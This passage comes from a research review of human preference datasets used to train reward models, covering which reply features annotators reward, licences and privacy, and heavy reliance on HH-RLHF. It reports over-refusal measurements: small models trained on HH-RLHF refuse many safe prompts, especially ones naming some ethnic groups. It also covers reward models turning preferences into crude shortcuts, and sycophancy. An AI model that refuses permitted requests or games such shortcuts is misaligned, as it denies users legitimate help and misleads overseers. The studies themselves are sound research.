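Sharma's team and Arena's operators chose in advance which features to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest them. For each of seven datasets, they removed questions with objectively correct answers and then worked in three steps:

1. They turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one reply's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 recurring features.
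2. A language model looked at pairs where a feature was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept only descriptions that held up on other pairs.
3. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

These features provided about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that an ordinary reward model achieved. Some of the largest and most revealing were:

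| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
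| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (from SHP) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The 19 points for formatting on Arena look far too large compared with the tiny weights in LMSYS's regression. The two analyses cover different votes and prompts. Their methods also differ, since Movva's team adjusted for length but not for which models wrote the replies. If stronger models also use more Markdown, the 19 points partly reflect those models' other strengths.

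The datasets agree on some preferences, such as direct answers and structured formatting, but conflict on others. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants cared most about formality. Reddit users preferred replies that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators marked them down. The most serious conflict is over refusals. HH-RLHF rewards a model for deflecting unethical requests, while Arena's voters overwhelmingly chose the reply that complied. Developers often mix several datasets in training, so a reward model may be trained both to reward and to penalise the same behaviour.

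A reward model can also learn unintended preferences from a dataset. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind Community Alignment's 34-point penalty for sustainability, they found that the subject was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Meta had asked a model for replies with diverse values, and some brought up the environment unprompted. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the penalty, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. They were right to reject the irrelevant replies, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it.

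### What happens after relabelling

Movva's team tried to change what a reward model learns about refusals from Arena's votes. They found the pairs where one reply most clearly refused and the other often contained unsafe content, and swapped the chosen and rejected labels for up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabelled data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark used for HelpSteer2.

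With the original votes, the model scored 8.9% on safety questions, where guessing would score about 25%. With 1,000 labels swapped, it scored 46.2%, which is still poor. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. So a small number of pairs, chosen by feature, caused much of the problem.

The same swap changed the rankings. When the researchers recalculated the Arena scores of the 30 models, 16 changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

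Relabelling of this kind replaces the voters' preference with the developer's policy. It differs from correcting mistakes because the voters who chose the compliant reply presumably meant to. The practice is easy to defend when the request is for help with a crime, but harder to defend for sexual roleplay between consenting adults, which Arena's voters also favoured. A developer who relabels such pairs should no longer describe the result as what users prefer.

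### Telling a preference from a shortcut

People may also have good reasons for liking the features in these studies. A longer answer often contains more information, a list is easier to scan, and agreeing with someone who is right is correct. Removing these preferences from the data could make a model worse for its users.

Annotators seem to know about some of these preferences. Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature that Movva's method had found in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from those absent from the pair. Both numbers are approximate because an AI judge did the matching, but the gap is large.

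Stable differences between people are another sign of real taste. Most of Community Alignment's annotators preferred bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's preference on this feature from up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices. Those differences should not have carried over to new conversations if the taste for lists were just a quirk of how the data was collected.

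Other correlations are hard to accept as preferences. Scale AI, which supplied annotators for HelpSteer, also runs a voting site. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), voters favoured replies that took longer to load, even after Scale AI adjusted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people associate a delay with careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the result.

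Experiments could settle many of these cases. To test formatting, researchers could write two versions of a reply with the same content, one plain and one with headings and bullet points, and show each to randomly chosen people. Any difference in votes would come from the formatting. To test length, they could compare added information with added padding. If people favor only the added information, they are not rewarding length itself. To test agreement, they could give annotators the correct answer before they choose. If the sycophantic reply then gets fewer votes, the lost votes were mistakes. Any remaining votes for it suggest that people like being agreed with.

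The reward model needs a separate test because it can turn a sensible human preference into a crude rule. In the example of the 1,000 pairs, annotators wanted complete answers, but the model learned to favour longer ones. Scoring padded copies of the same replies would reveal this, as would checking whether the model still favours long replies to questions that need only one line.

Such experiments on people cost more than reanalysing old votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting on Arena, but the site's later study of tone relied on ordinary votes.

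## Licences, consent and privacy

Someone who downloads a preference dataset gets the work of several people and companies, but the licence on the download page usually comes from just one of them. Up to four parties can have an interest in a single row:

- the author of the prompt, who normally owns the copyright in anything longer than a short phrase
- the author of the replies, or the company whose model wrote them
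- the annotator who judged them
- the compiler, who gathered the rows and chose the licence.

A dataset's compiler can license only the rights it holds. Suppose a visitor to Chatbot Arena pastes in a friend's poem, asks two models to improve it and votes for one version. Arena can publish the conversation under an open licence, but that licence doesn't cover the poem, because the friend still owns it and never agreed to license it.

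The US Copyright Office considers text written entirely by a machine ineligible for copyright, so AI companies rely on contracts to restrict the use of their models' replies. These contracts often forbid customers to use the replies to build competing models. Such a contract binds whoever accepted it and compiled the dataset, but it is less clear how it affects others who download the dataset.

Copyright rarely protects an annotator's vote on its own, because a vote is closer to a fact than to a piece of writing. Annotators' interests are mostly in pay, consent and privacy.

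### What the licences cover

Most of the licences in the table are standard. MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences with few conditions. CC-BY-4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, including commercial use, as long as credit is given. CC-BY-NC-4.0 is the same but excludes commercial use.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the replies | Compiler's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
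| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | Anthropic's models | MIT |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Mostly volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Users of ChatGPT | 17 models | CC-BY-4.0 |
| PRISM | Paid participants | 21 models | CC-BY-4.0 for human text, CC-BY-NC-4.0 for replies |
| Community Alignment | Meta and paid annotators | Models, including Meta's Llama | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations (33,000) | Visitors | 20 models | CC-BY-4.0 for prompts, CC-BY-NC-4.0 for replies |
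| Arena 140K | Visitors | 53 models | Listed as CC-BY-4.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors | 25 models | Its own agreement |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | No standard licence |

HH-RLHF is the simplest case because Anthropic controlled almost everything in the files. The company paid for the prompts and labels, and its own models wrote nearly all the replies.

PRISM's split licence allows commercial use of the prompts but only non-commercial use of the model replies. Companies therefore can't use its preference pairs commercially, because each pair includes two replies. Kirk and colleagues add that anyone using the replies must also follow the original model providers' licences.

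The Arena releases have different terms. LMSYS told users of the first release to follow each model's terms when using its replies directly. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the 140K set as CC-BY-4.0, but one licence can't settle the terms of 53 different models. LMSYS-Chat-1M has the strictest terms. People who download it must accept an agreement that forbids them to share copies and lets LMSYS require them to delete the data, though deletion wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from it.

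### SHP and Reddit's terms

SHP's compilers had very few rights to the data that they could pass on. According to Stanford's documentation, they scraped Reddit under its terms for automated access, without contacting the company or signing an agreement. Under those terms, Reddit users owned their posts, and the company granted a "non-exclusive, non-transferable, non-sublicensable, and revocable license to copy and display" them.

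Reddit's licence was "non-sublicensable", so Stanford could not license the comments to anyone else, and "revocable", so Reddit could withdraw its permission. It allowed Stanford to "copy and display" the comments but did not mention training a model. The compilers take no responsibility for how others use the data, and they reserve the right to change both the dataset and its terms. They also point out that other researchers had released Reddit data without any licence, a practice that was common but not necessarily lawful.

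Stanford last updated this documentation on 1 March 2023. In April, Reddit announced that it would start charging heavy users of its API, the interface through which programs fetch posts. That summer, new terms barred people from training AI on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. Reddit later sold access to Google and OpenAI. A research group could no longer collect a new SHP in the same way. It is less clear whether the change affects earlier copies, but a revocable licence gives them little protection.

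### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025, accusing it of scraping posts to train its chatbot. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the claims included breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but not copyright infringement. Reddit doesn't own its users' posts, which makes a copyright claim difficult. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in the article, said state law gives Reddit more ways to protect its data.

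Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. If the court had agreed, federal copyright law could have displaced Reddit's state-law claims. The court rejected the argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026), the court reasoned that the claims concern limits on access to the site, strain on its servers, privacy promises to users and alleged false statements by Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, adds that Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited 100,000 alleged visits by its bots.

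The ruling decided only which court should hear the case. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) suggests that website owners other than Reddit may now bring similar claims in state courts, in addition to federal copyright claims, because many AI companies gathered training data in the same way.

Reddit brought a second suit in October 2025, against the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, including SerpApi. The scrapers had allegedly taken Reddit posts from Google's search results. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that such cases are part of an effort to restrict access to the web and charge for it. A federal judge in Manhattan mostly refused to dismiss the suit around the end of July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

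Neither case is about a research dataset. Reddit's claims against Anthropic wouldn't easily apply to someone who only downloads SHP, because they don't visit Reddit's site or put any load on its servers. Commenters would still own the copyright in their comments, though. The risk is probably small for an academic but more serious for a company with money to lose.

### Stack Exchange's share-alike licence

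Stack Exchange contributors publish their questions and answers under CC BY-SA, which allows copying, adaptation and commercial use. Unlike Reddit's old permission, this licence cannot be revoked as long as the person reusing the text follows its conditions.

Anyone who publishes an adapted version of the Stack Exchange pairs must credit the source and use the same licence. A team that cleans up the pairs therefore can't reissue them under CC-BY or keep a published version proprietary. Nobody has settled whether a model trained on the text counts as an adaptation. If it does, a company that distributes the model might have to share it on the same terms; otherwise, the share-alike condition affects only people who republish the text.

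Since 2024, the company behind Stack Exchange has asked people who download its bulk data files to agree not to train language models on them, although the CC BY-SA licence itself has no such restriction. Earlier copies don't come with that request.

### How NVIDIA kept ChatGPT's text out

NVIDIA wanted HelpSteer3-Preference to have a licence that businesses could rely on, and to avoid the difficulty with UltraFeedback and Nectar. The labels in those two datasets came from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of such data.

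For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA took replies only from models that allowed commercial use. It had to sign a contract to use and release replies from two Mistral models, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, under a permissive licence.

NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in longer conversations for the same reason, and annotators saw only the new turns. A user's message can still quote ChatGPT, but the dataset should contain very little of ChatGPT's text.

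The prompts themselves are the weakest part of the arrangement. They came from two collections:

- **ShareGPT** holds conversations that people chose to publish through a tool for sharing ChatGPT links. NVIDIA's source carries a CC0 dedication, by which an owner gives up all rights. But a compiler can't give up rights that belong to the users, and someone who shares an amusing chat hasn't necessarily agreed to put it in the public domain.
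- **WildChat** offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect and publish the conversations. That is much better evidence of consent. Its licence, ODC-BY, covers rights in the database as a whole and not necessarily in each message.

A cautious company could train only on the General and STEM subsets, whose prompts came from WildChat, and still have 23,556 samples, more than half of the dataset.

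### What annotators agreed to and what they earned

NVIDIA's vendors obtained consent from every HelpSteer3 annotator to use their work to train models. Of the datasets in this report, HelpSteer3 has the most direct match between what annotators agreed to and how their data is used, but the consent doesn't cover the people who wrote the prompts.

PRISM's consent form was longer and more open about risk. In it, the team warned participants that the models might produce harmful text, told them that it would publish the data, and gave them 14 days to withdraw it. The form describes the purpose as research, but the licence on the human-written text also allows commercial use, so participants in the Oxford study might be surprised to find their messages in a company's product.

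Consent was weaker on Arena. According to Zheng and colleagues, visitors gave permission for the release of their conversations by accepting the site's terms of use, though they did know they were using a research site. OpenAssistant's volunteers had set out to build a public dataset, while nobody asked the Reddit users in SHP for consent.

Scale AI, the largest vendor, describes its pay rates as fair and competitive and says they depend on the project, the skills required and local living costs, but Wang and colleagues give no figures. The other HelpSteer3 vendor, Translated, says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. It also limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work.

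Kirk and colleagues describe PRISM's pay of £9 an hour as fair. The UK minimum wage for employees aged 23 and over was £10.42 at the time, though it didn't apply to study participants. Community Alignment paid at least $28 an hour, around two and a half times PRISM's rate. Kirk's team also acknowledge the broader problem that people whose feedback improves a model have no guaranteed share in the profits.

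### Removing personal data

Dataset creators usually protect people by searching the text for personal details before releasing it, but automatic searches are crude. PRISM's software flagged 167 pieces of text written by participants, and the researchers read them all and found no personal data. The software also flagged 944 model replies, which the researchers did not check by hand. It looked only for things like phone numbers and email addresses, so it would have missed someone who named their village and employer.

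PRISM's profiles also create a risk that someone could identify participants. Participants discussed abortion, disputes at work and intimate relationships, and the files link those conversations to age, religion and country. Outside the UK and the US, the country studies were small enough that a few such details could single out one person. The terms forbid attempts to identify participants, and Kirk's team promise to deal with removal requests within 30 days of verifying them, but they can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

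For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA filtered the conversations with software and by hand, then told annotators to flag and skip any that still contained real names, addresses or similar details. Community Alignment's annotators were told to stay anonymous and keep personal details out of their prompts, according to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026).

Arena's operators say they try to remove personal data before releasing conversations. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, says the same about data shared with AI companies. But those companies already receive the prompts their own models answer, perhaps with personal details still included. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* says that outside AI providers may use personal information in prompts to run the service "and for other purposes".

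LMSYS-Chat-1M could be especially embarrassing for the people whose conversations it contains. Its compilers kept about 54,000 conversations that a filter had flagged, mostly for sexual content, so that researchers could study them. Users didn't need an account to chat, so anyone who later wanted a conversation removed would have trouble proving it was theirs.

SHP is the easiest dataset to trace to its writers. Its files leave out usernames but include an ID for every post and comment, which anyone can use to find the original on Reddit and often its author. The dataset has 7,219 pairs from a forum for medical questions and 23,287 from one for legal advice. Stanford left out comments from accounts that had already been deleted, but a comment deleted today will remain in every existing copy of SHP.

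### Which datasets a company can use with least doubt

HH-RLHF probably carries the least legal risk, because Anthropic controlled nearly all of its contents and chose a permissive licence. It is also among the safest for its annotators' privacy. It omits worker IDs, which frustrates researchers but makes annotators hard to trace.

HelpSteer3-Preference is a better choice for most companies, since its replies are more recent and NVIDIA documented where they came from. The remaining doubt is about its ShareGPT prompts. No other company's terms apply to the replies in the original HelpSteer, because NVIDIA's own model generated them, but reward models trained on it performed poorly. Community Alignment is also a reasonable choice, with a permissive licence and replies that came at least partly from its compiler's own model.

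OpenAssistant's licence is just as permissive, but an unknown number of its volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT, and the project couldn't license OpenAI's text. A company using Arena's releases would need to check each model's terms. The releases name the models in each battle, so the company could keep only the rows in which both models' terms allow training, but this would exclude many of the strongest models. PRISM's model replies are licensed only for non-commercial use, which rules the dataset out for most products, and SHP has no licence from the people who wrote its text.

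## How far research relies on a few of these datasets

HH-RLHF became a default choice for research partly because it was released early and under a permissive licence. By November 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited the paper that introduced it, and the makers of more than 200 models on Hugging Face had listed it as training data, according to Chehbouni and colleagues.

Neither figure measures reliance well. A paper can cite HH-RLHF without using the data, and the model count covers only public models whose makers filled in the right field. To find out what the citations meant, Chehbouni's team reviewed the 100 citing papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant, a ranking that depends partly on how often other papers cite them. The team excluded four papers that it couldn't access or that hardly discussed the work.

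They classified only 16 of the papers as using the data. Eight of those used it to test a training method without focusing on safety, and eight used it for safety work. The other 80 or so cited it as background. If the same share held for all 1,000 citations, about 160 papers would have used HH-RLHF by late 2024, though influential papers aren't a random sample.

The 16 papers still matter a great deal because they include the reports on Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's first Qwen models, as well as *QLoRA* and the sycophancy study by Sharma's team. About half of the surveyed papers also mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually describing reduced helpfulness as a consequence of making a model safe. Bai's team had attributed the trade-off partly to how they collected their data. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this qualification was lost, making a weakness of one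 dataset look like a general rule.

### What HH-RLHF teaches a model about safety

Chehbouni's team checked its sorting of the chosen harmlessness conversations by labelling 400 of them a second time. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, but the overall share of conversations in each category barely changed. The team also tested what models learn from the data.

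They also compared the words in the prompts and found that the two parts of the dataset have almost no subjects in common. In the helpfulness part, people asked for help with cooking, history and holidays, while the attacks in the harmlessness part were about things like piracy, alcohol and crime. Among words for groups of people, "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the harmlessness part. A model could therefore learn to treat the mention of some groups as a sign of danger.

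To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three older models that had never had safety training. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen replies and then applied DPO. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness data, another on all of HH-RLHF, and a third on a filtered copy that excluded any prompt containing one of 50 identity terms. The filter removed about 4% of the training pairs.

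The test was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

| Model and training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, all of HH-RLHF | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2, filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
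| Pythia, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia, all of HH-RLHF | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia, filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT, all of HH-RLHF | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT, filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more unsafe requests. It also made GPT-2 less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the chance that at least one of 25 replies was toxic fell from 54% to 16%.

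But some of these refusals are just confused replies. The researchers counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the models often apologized for not understanding. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on helpfulness data gave an answer, though a poor one. The version trained on all of HH-RLHF replied that it didn't understand the question and asked the user to rephrase it. Workers had often preferred a confused reply to a harmful one, and the model learned to give confused replies.

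The results for identity terms are more worrying. Chehbouni's team substituted each of the 50 terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on all of HH-RLHF refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 20% of those with the word "older". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for nearly every term.

But the filter didn't make the models better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in general. For GPT-2, the gap between its refusal rates on safe and unsafe prompts was 27.5 points before filtering and 26.0 after, so the filtered model was mostly less cautious. These models are also small and old, and a larger one might cope better with the same data, as Bai's team found with reward models trained on both parts together.

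### Still a main test in 2026

Researchers still use HH-RLHF as a main test. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used it to compare ten language models as reward models. They measured each with ROC-AUC, a score of how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None reached 0.74 from the text alone. When they also gave the models each reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close its meaning was to the prompt's, the best score rose to 0.84.

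That gain is surprisingly large, since a language model can already detect a reply's length and whether it refuses. The gain may also depend heavily on the dataset. Annotators often preferred refusals in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, while Chatbot Arena's voters overwhelmingly reject them, so a reward model that learned to score refusals from HH-RLHF would probably mispredict Arena's votes.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used HH-RLHF, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and the AI-labelled UltraFeedback to test whether a very small model can replace most human labels. Two other projects from 2026, by Pan's team and Song's team, had a better reason than habit to choose an old dataset like HH-RLHF, because they were looking for wrong labels in it. Pan's team also used SHP.

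### Datasets inside other datasets

Research also relies on these datasets indirectly. Developers often combine existing datasets into a mixture, and others then train on the mixture without mentioning what went into it.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) presents a compact training set for reward models, built only from public data. Of its roughly 80,000 pairs, 7,221 (about 9%) come from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had 10,681 prompts, and some were probably dropped because their two replies had equal scores. The set also includes pairs from four Magpie datasets, which were generated entirely by language models.

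Two years later, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the reward model in *RIGHTDIFF* on the Skywork collection, HelpSteer3, and one set each of mathematics and code pairs. The model lists the differences between two replies, selects the ones that matter and then picks the better reply. They describe the Skywork collection as covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, but don't mention that it includes HelpSteer2. A reader would have to look up the earlier paper to learn that the model was trained on labels from two generations of NVIDIA's annotators.

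The route from those annotators to a finished chat model looks like this:

| Stage | Who or what made the judgments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | About 1,000 annotators, at least three per reply | Scores for two replies to each of 10,681 prompts |
| Skywork collection, 2024 | The same scores, turned into choices | 7,221 pairs among about 80,000 |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | More than 6,400 annotators, at least three per pair | 40,476 comparisons |
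| *RIGHTDIFF* pool, 2026 | A large Qwen model that had to agree with each existing label | About 109,000 pairs from all four sources |
| *RIGHTDIFF* training set, 2026 | The partly trained reward model, used to find harder pairs | 50,000 worked examples and 5,000 harder pairs |
| Chat model, 2026 | The finished reward model | Preferences for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO |

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 supply at most about 44% of the 109,000 pairs. Much of the rest records no human preference. The code pairs, for instance, match a working program with a copy that contains a bug. Yet the *RIGHTDIFF* paper calls the label on each pair the "ground-truth human label".

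Qwen's role also limits what the human labels can do. *RIGHTDIFF* discarded every pair on which Qwen and the annotators disagreed, including any where people had seen something that Qwen missed. The annotators could therefore veto Qwen's judgment but not correct it. NVIDIA had already removed many of the pairs on which its annotators disagreed with one another. As a result, the reward model is trained on preferences that several people and a language model share.

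*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same four sources and pool of about 109,000 pairs. The two papers share a first author and appeared in the same month, so they count as one research group's choice of data rather than two independent ones.

Some later datasets derive from HH-RLHF. BeaverTails, a safety dataset with more than 300,000 pairs, draws on Anthropic's red-teaming data. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, its annotators judged 45% of the preferred replies to be harmful, close to the share the audit found among HH-RLHF's chosen replies. This is unsurprising because prompts designed to provoke a model often get two bad replies.

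Hidden reuse can also distort an experiment's results. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of HH-RLHF's labels, a reward model built on the base Llama 2 7B kept 79% of its best accuracy, while one built on the chat version kept 93%. Meta had trained the chat version partly on HH-RLHF, so it had probably already learned many of the correct preferences. On UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, which came out after Llama 2, the two versions were within about two points of each other. But the chat version was also more robust on PKU-SafeRLHF, so prior exposure may not fully explain the difference.

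### When the dataset decides the result

If every dataset led to the same conclusions, it wouldn't matter much that researchers use the same few. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, tested this by training the same models with DPO on five public datasets while keeping every other setting fixed. They chose datasets that appear often in papers and on download sites:

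- TuluDPO, the mixture behind the open Tülu 3 models
- ORPO, another general-purpose mixture
- UltraFeedback, with labels from GPT-4
- HelpSteer, with ratings from people
- Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks.

The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks for a Llama and a Qwen model, along with the Llama model's scores on a school science test (ARC-Challenge) and a programming test (HumanEval).

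| Preference data | Llama, average | Qwen, average | Llama, science | Llama, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.1 | 70.7 |

Whether DPO appears to help a model answer science questions depends on the preference dataset. Training on TuluDPO improved the score by three points, training on HelpSteer had almost no effect, and training on the code pairs seemed to do serious damage. The base model matters too, since HelpSteer did slightly better than the code pairs on Llama and worse on Qwen.

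These results don't show that human ratings are worse than AI labels, because HelpSteer is much smaller than the general-purpose mixtures and Djuhera and colleagues rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. They then made a new mixture, UltraMix, from the best pairs in all five sources. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on key benchmarks, so even the weaker datasets contained some useful pairs.

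Ivison and colleagues had earlier found something similar in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), where they varied the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts one at a time. Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from DPO to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, improved results by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% elsewhere. Many papers that test a new algorithm on one fixed dataset may therefore be studying a choice that matters less than the data.

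Reward models depend on the dataset in a similar way. Shen and colleagues found that models trained on UltraFeedback did best on RewardBench's chat questions, those trained on HH-RLHF did best on its reasoning questions, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did best on its safety questions. The benefit of collecting more data also varied. Doubling the amount of PKU-SafeRLHF data raised accuracy on unseen pairs by 2.4 to 4.7%, at least twice the gain that Stiennon's team found for summaries.

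A method can also score better on a dataset by exploiting its regularities, without learning the reasons behind its labels. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* tested this on HelpSteer3's validation pairs, using references that a language model had drawn up from the annotators' written feedback. The reward model compares replies on several criteria and then names a winner. Rewarding it only for naming the right winner raised its accuracy on winners from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, a drop that checking only the winners would have missed. Supervising the criteria as well raised both figures, to 76.7% and 65.8%.

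HH-RLHF's replies come from models of 2021 and 2022, so they are off-policy for newer models. Researchers often reduce the mismatch by first training the new model to imitate the chosen replies, as Chehbouni's team did. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* does the same with models including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. This step makes the preference pairs more relevant to the model by pulling it towards the answers of a much weaker one. Good results afterwards mostly show that a method can repair the damage from this step or improve on a low standard. The method might do nothing for a model that already answers well.

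Papers that test on HH-RLHF usually describe the result as a better fit to human preferences, but those preferences come largely from a few dozen English-speaking workers in the US. In PRISM, model rankings changed depending on who did the rating, and a method's gain on HH-RLHF could also shrink or reverse with other people's labels. Researchers can't check this using HH-RLHF alone because the dataset doesn't identify its workers.

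Errors in HH-RLHF's test labels can reverse the ranking of two models if the errors share a cause. Suppose the labels on 100 of 1,000 test pairs wrongly favour a polished but false reply. Model A never prefers these replies and model B always does. On the other 900 pairs, A is right 680 times and B 640 times. B then scores 74% to A's 68% with the faulty labels, although A would score 78% to B's 64% with correct ones. When many papers use the same test set, they all repeat the same mistake, and their agreement makes it look more credible.

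### When a shared dataset is good enough

One good reason to keep using old datasets is cost. At Lambert's 2026 price of at least a dollar per label, relabelling HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs would cost more than $160,000, which few university groups could pay to test an idea.

Shared data and tests also let readers compare results that no single paper puts side by side. The *RIGHTDIFF* paper, for example, reports that its model surpasses all open reward models. The larger version of that model scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, but NVIDIA had reported 82.4% in 2025 with a model about nine times the size. The newer result may still be impressive for a small model, and the paper's headline figure averages RM-Bench with RewardBench, but the claim holds only among the models in the paper's own comparison.

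Label quality hardly matters for some research questions. If two algorithms are used to train the same starting model on the same pairs, flaws in the data affect both results. Almost any dataset will do for testing whether a new version of DPO uses less memory or runs on long conversations without crashing.

The same is true of much theoretical work. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, proves how quickly DPO converges when each person's preferences stay on their own device and the devices share only updates to the model. One term in the result grows with how much people's preferences differ and with the number of training steps each device takes between updates, since frequent updates keep the devices from drifting apart. Under its stated assumptions, the proof holds for any dataset. But estimating the drift among real users requires data that links judgments to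 people, such as PRISM or Community Alignment. Splitting HH-RLHF at random into imaginary users would make them far too alike.

The defence therefore works for claims about an algorithm's mechanics but not for claims about what people want. It works only partly for claims that one algorithm produces better replies than another. A shared dataset is a reasonable place to start with these, but its flaws may not affect both algorithms equally. An algorithm that ignores pairs it scores as doubtful will have an advantage on HH-RLHF that it might lose on cleaner data. Repeating the test on a second dataset with different annotators and newer replies is an easy way to check.

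### Labels from AI instead of people

Djuhera's team picked five datasets for their popularity, and only one of them, HelpSteer, relied on human ratings. HH-RLHF, SHP and OpenAssistant were not among the five. By late 2025, open research had largely moved to AI-labelled data, at least for training chat models with DPO.

Early comparisons suggested that AI labels could safely replace human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used OpenAI's summaries and both parts of HH-RLHF to compare models trained with each kind of label. For summaries and helpful replies, people liked the two kinds of model about equally. In the harmlessness test, they judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained with AI labels and 76% from the one trained with human labels. HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels often mark a harmful or meaningless reply as chosen, so the gap may be due more to this one dataset than to AI being better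 than people at recognizing harm.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* takes the idea further by using a labelling model with as few as 125 million parameters. The method has three steps:

1. Train the small model as a reward model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs.
2. Have it choose the better reply in each of the remaining pairs.
3. Train a larger model on those choices, giving each pair a weight that depends on the small model's confidence.

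If the small model scores the chosen reply d points above the rejected one, the weight is:

weight = 2 × (σ(d) − 0.5)

A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0. A one-point lead gives 0.46 and a three-point lead gives 0.91, so a clear choice counts about twice as much as a moderate one.

On HH-RLHF, this method beat ordinary DPO with human labels. A simpler version, which kept only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident, also beat training on all the human labels. Without weighting or selection, the small model's labels still beat the human ones on the harmlessness data and on the combined data, but not on the helpfulness data.

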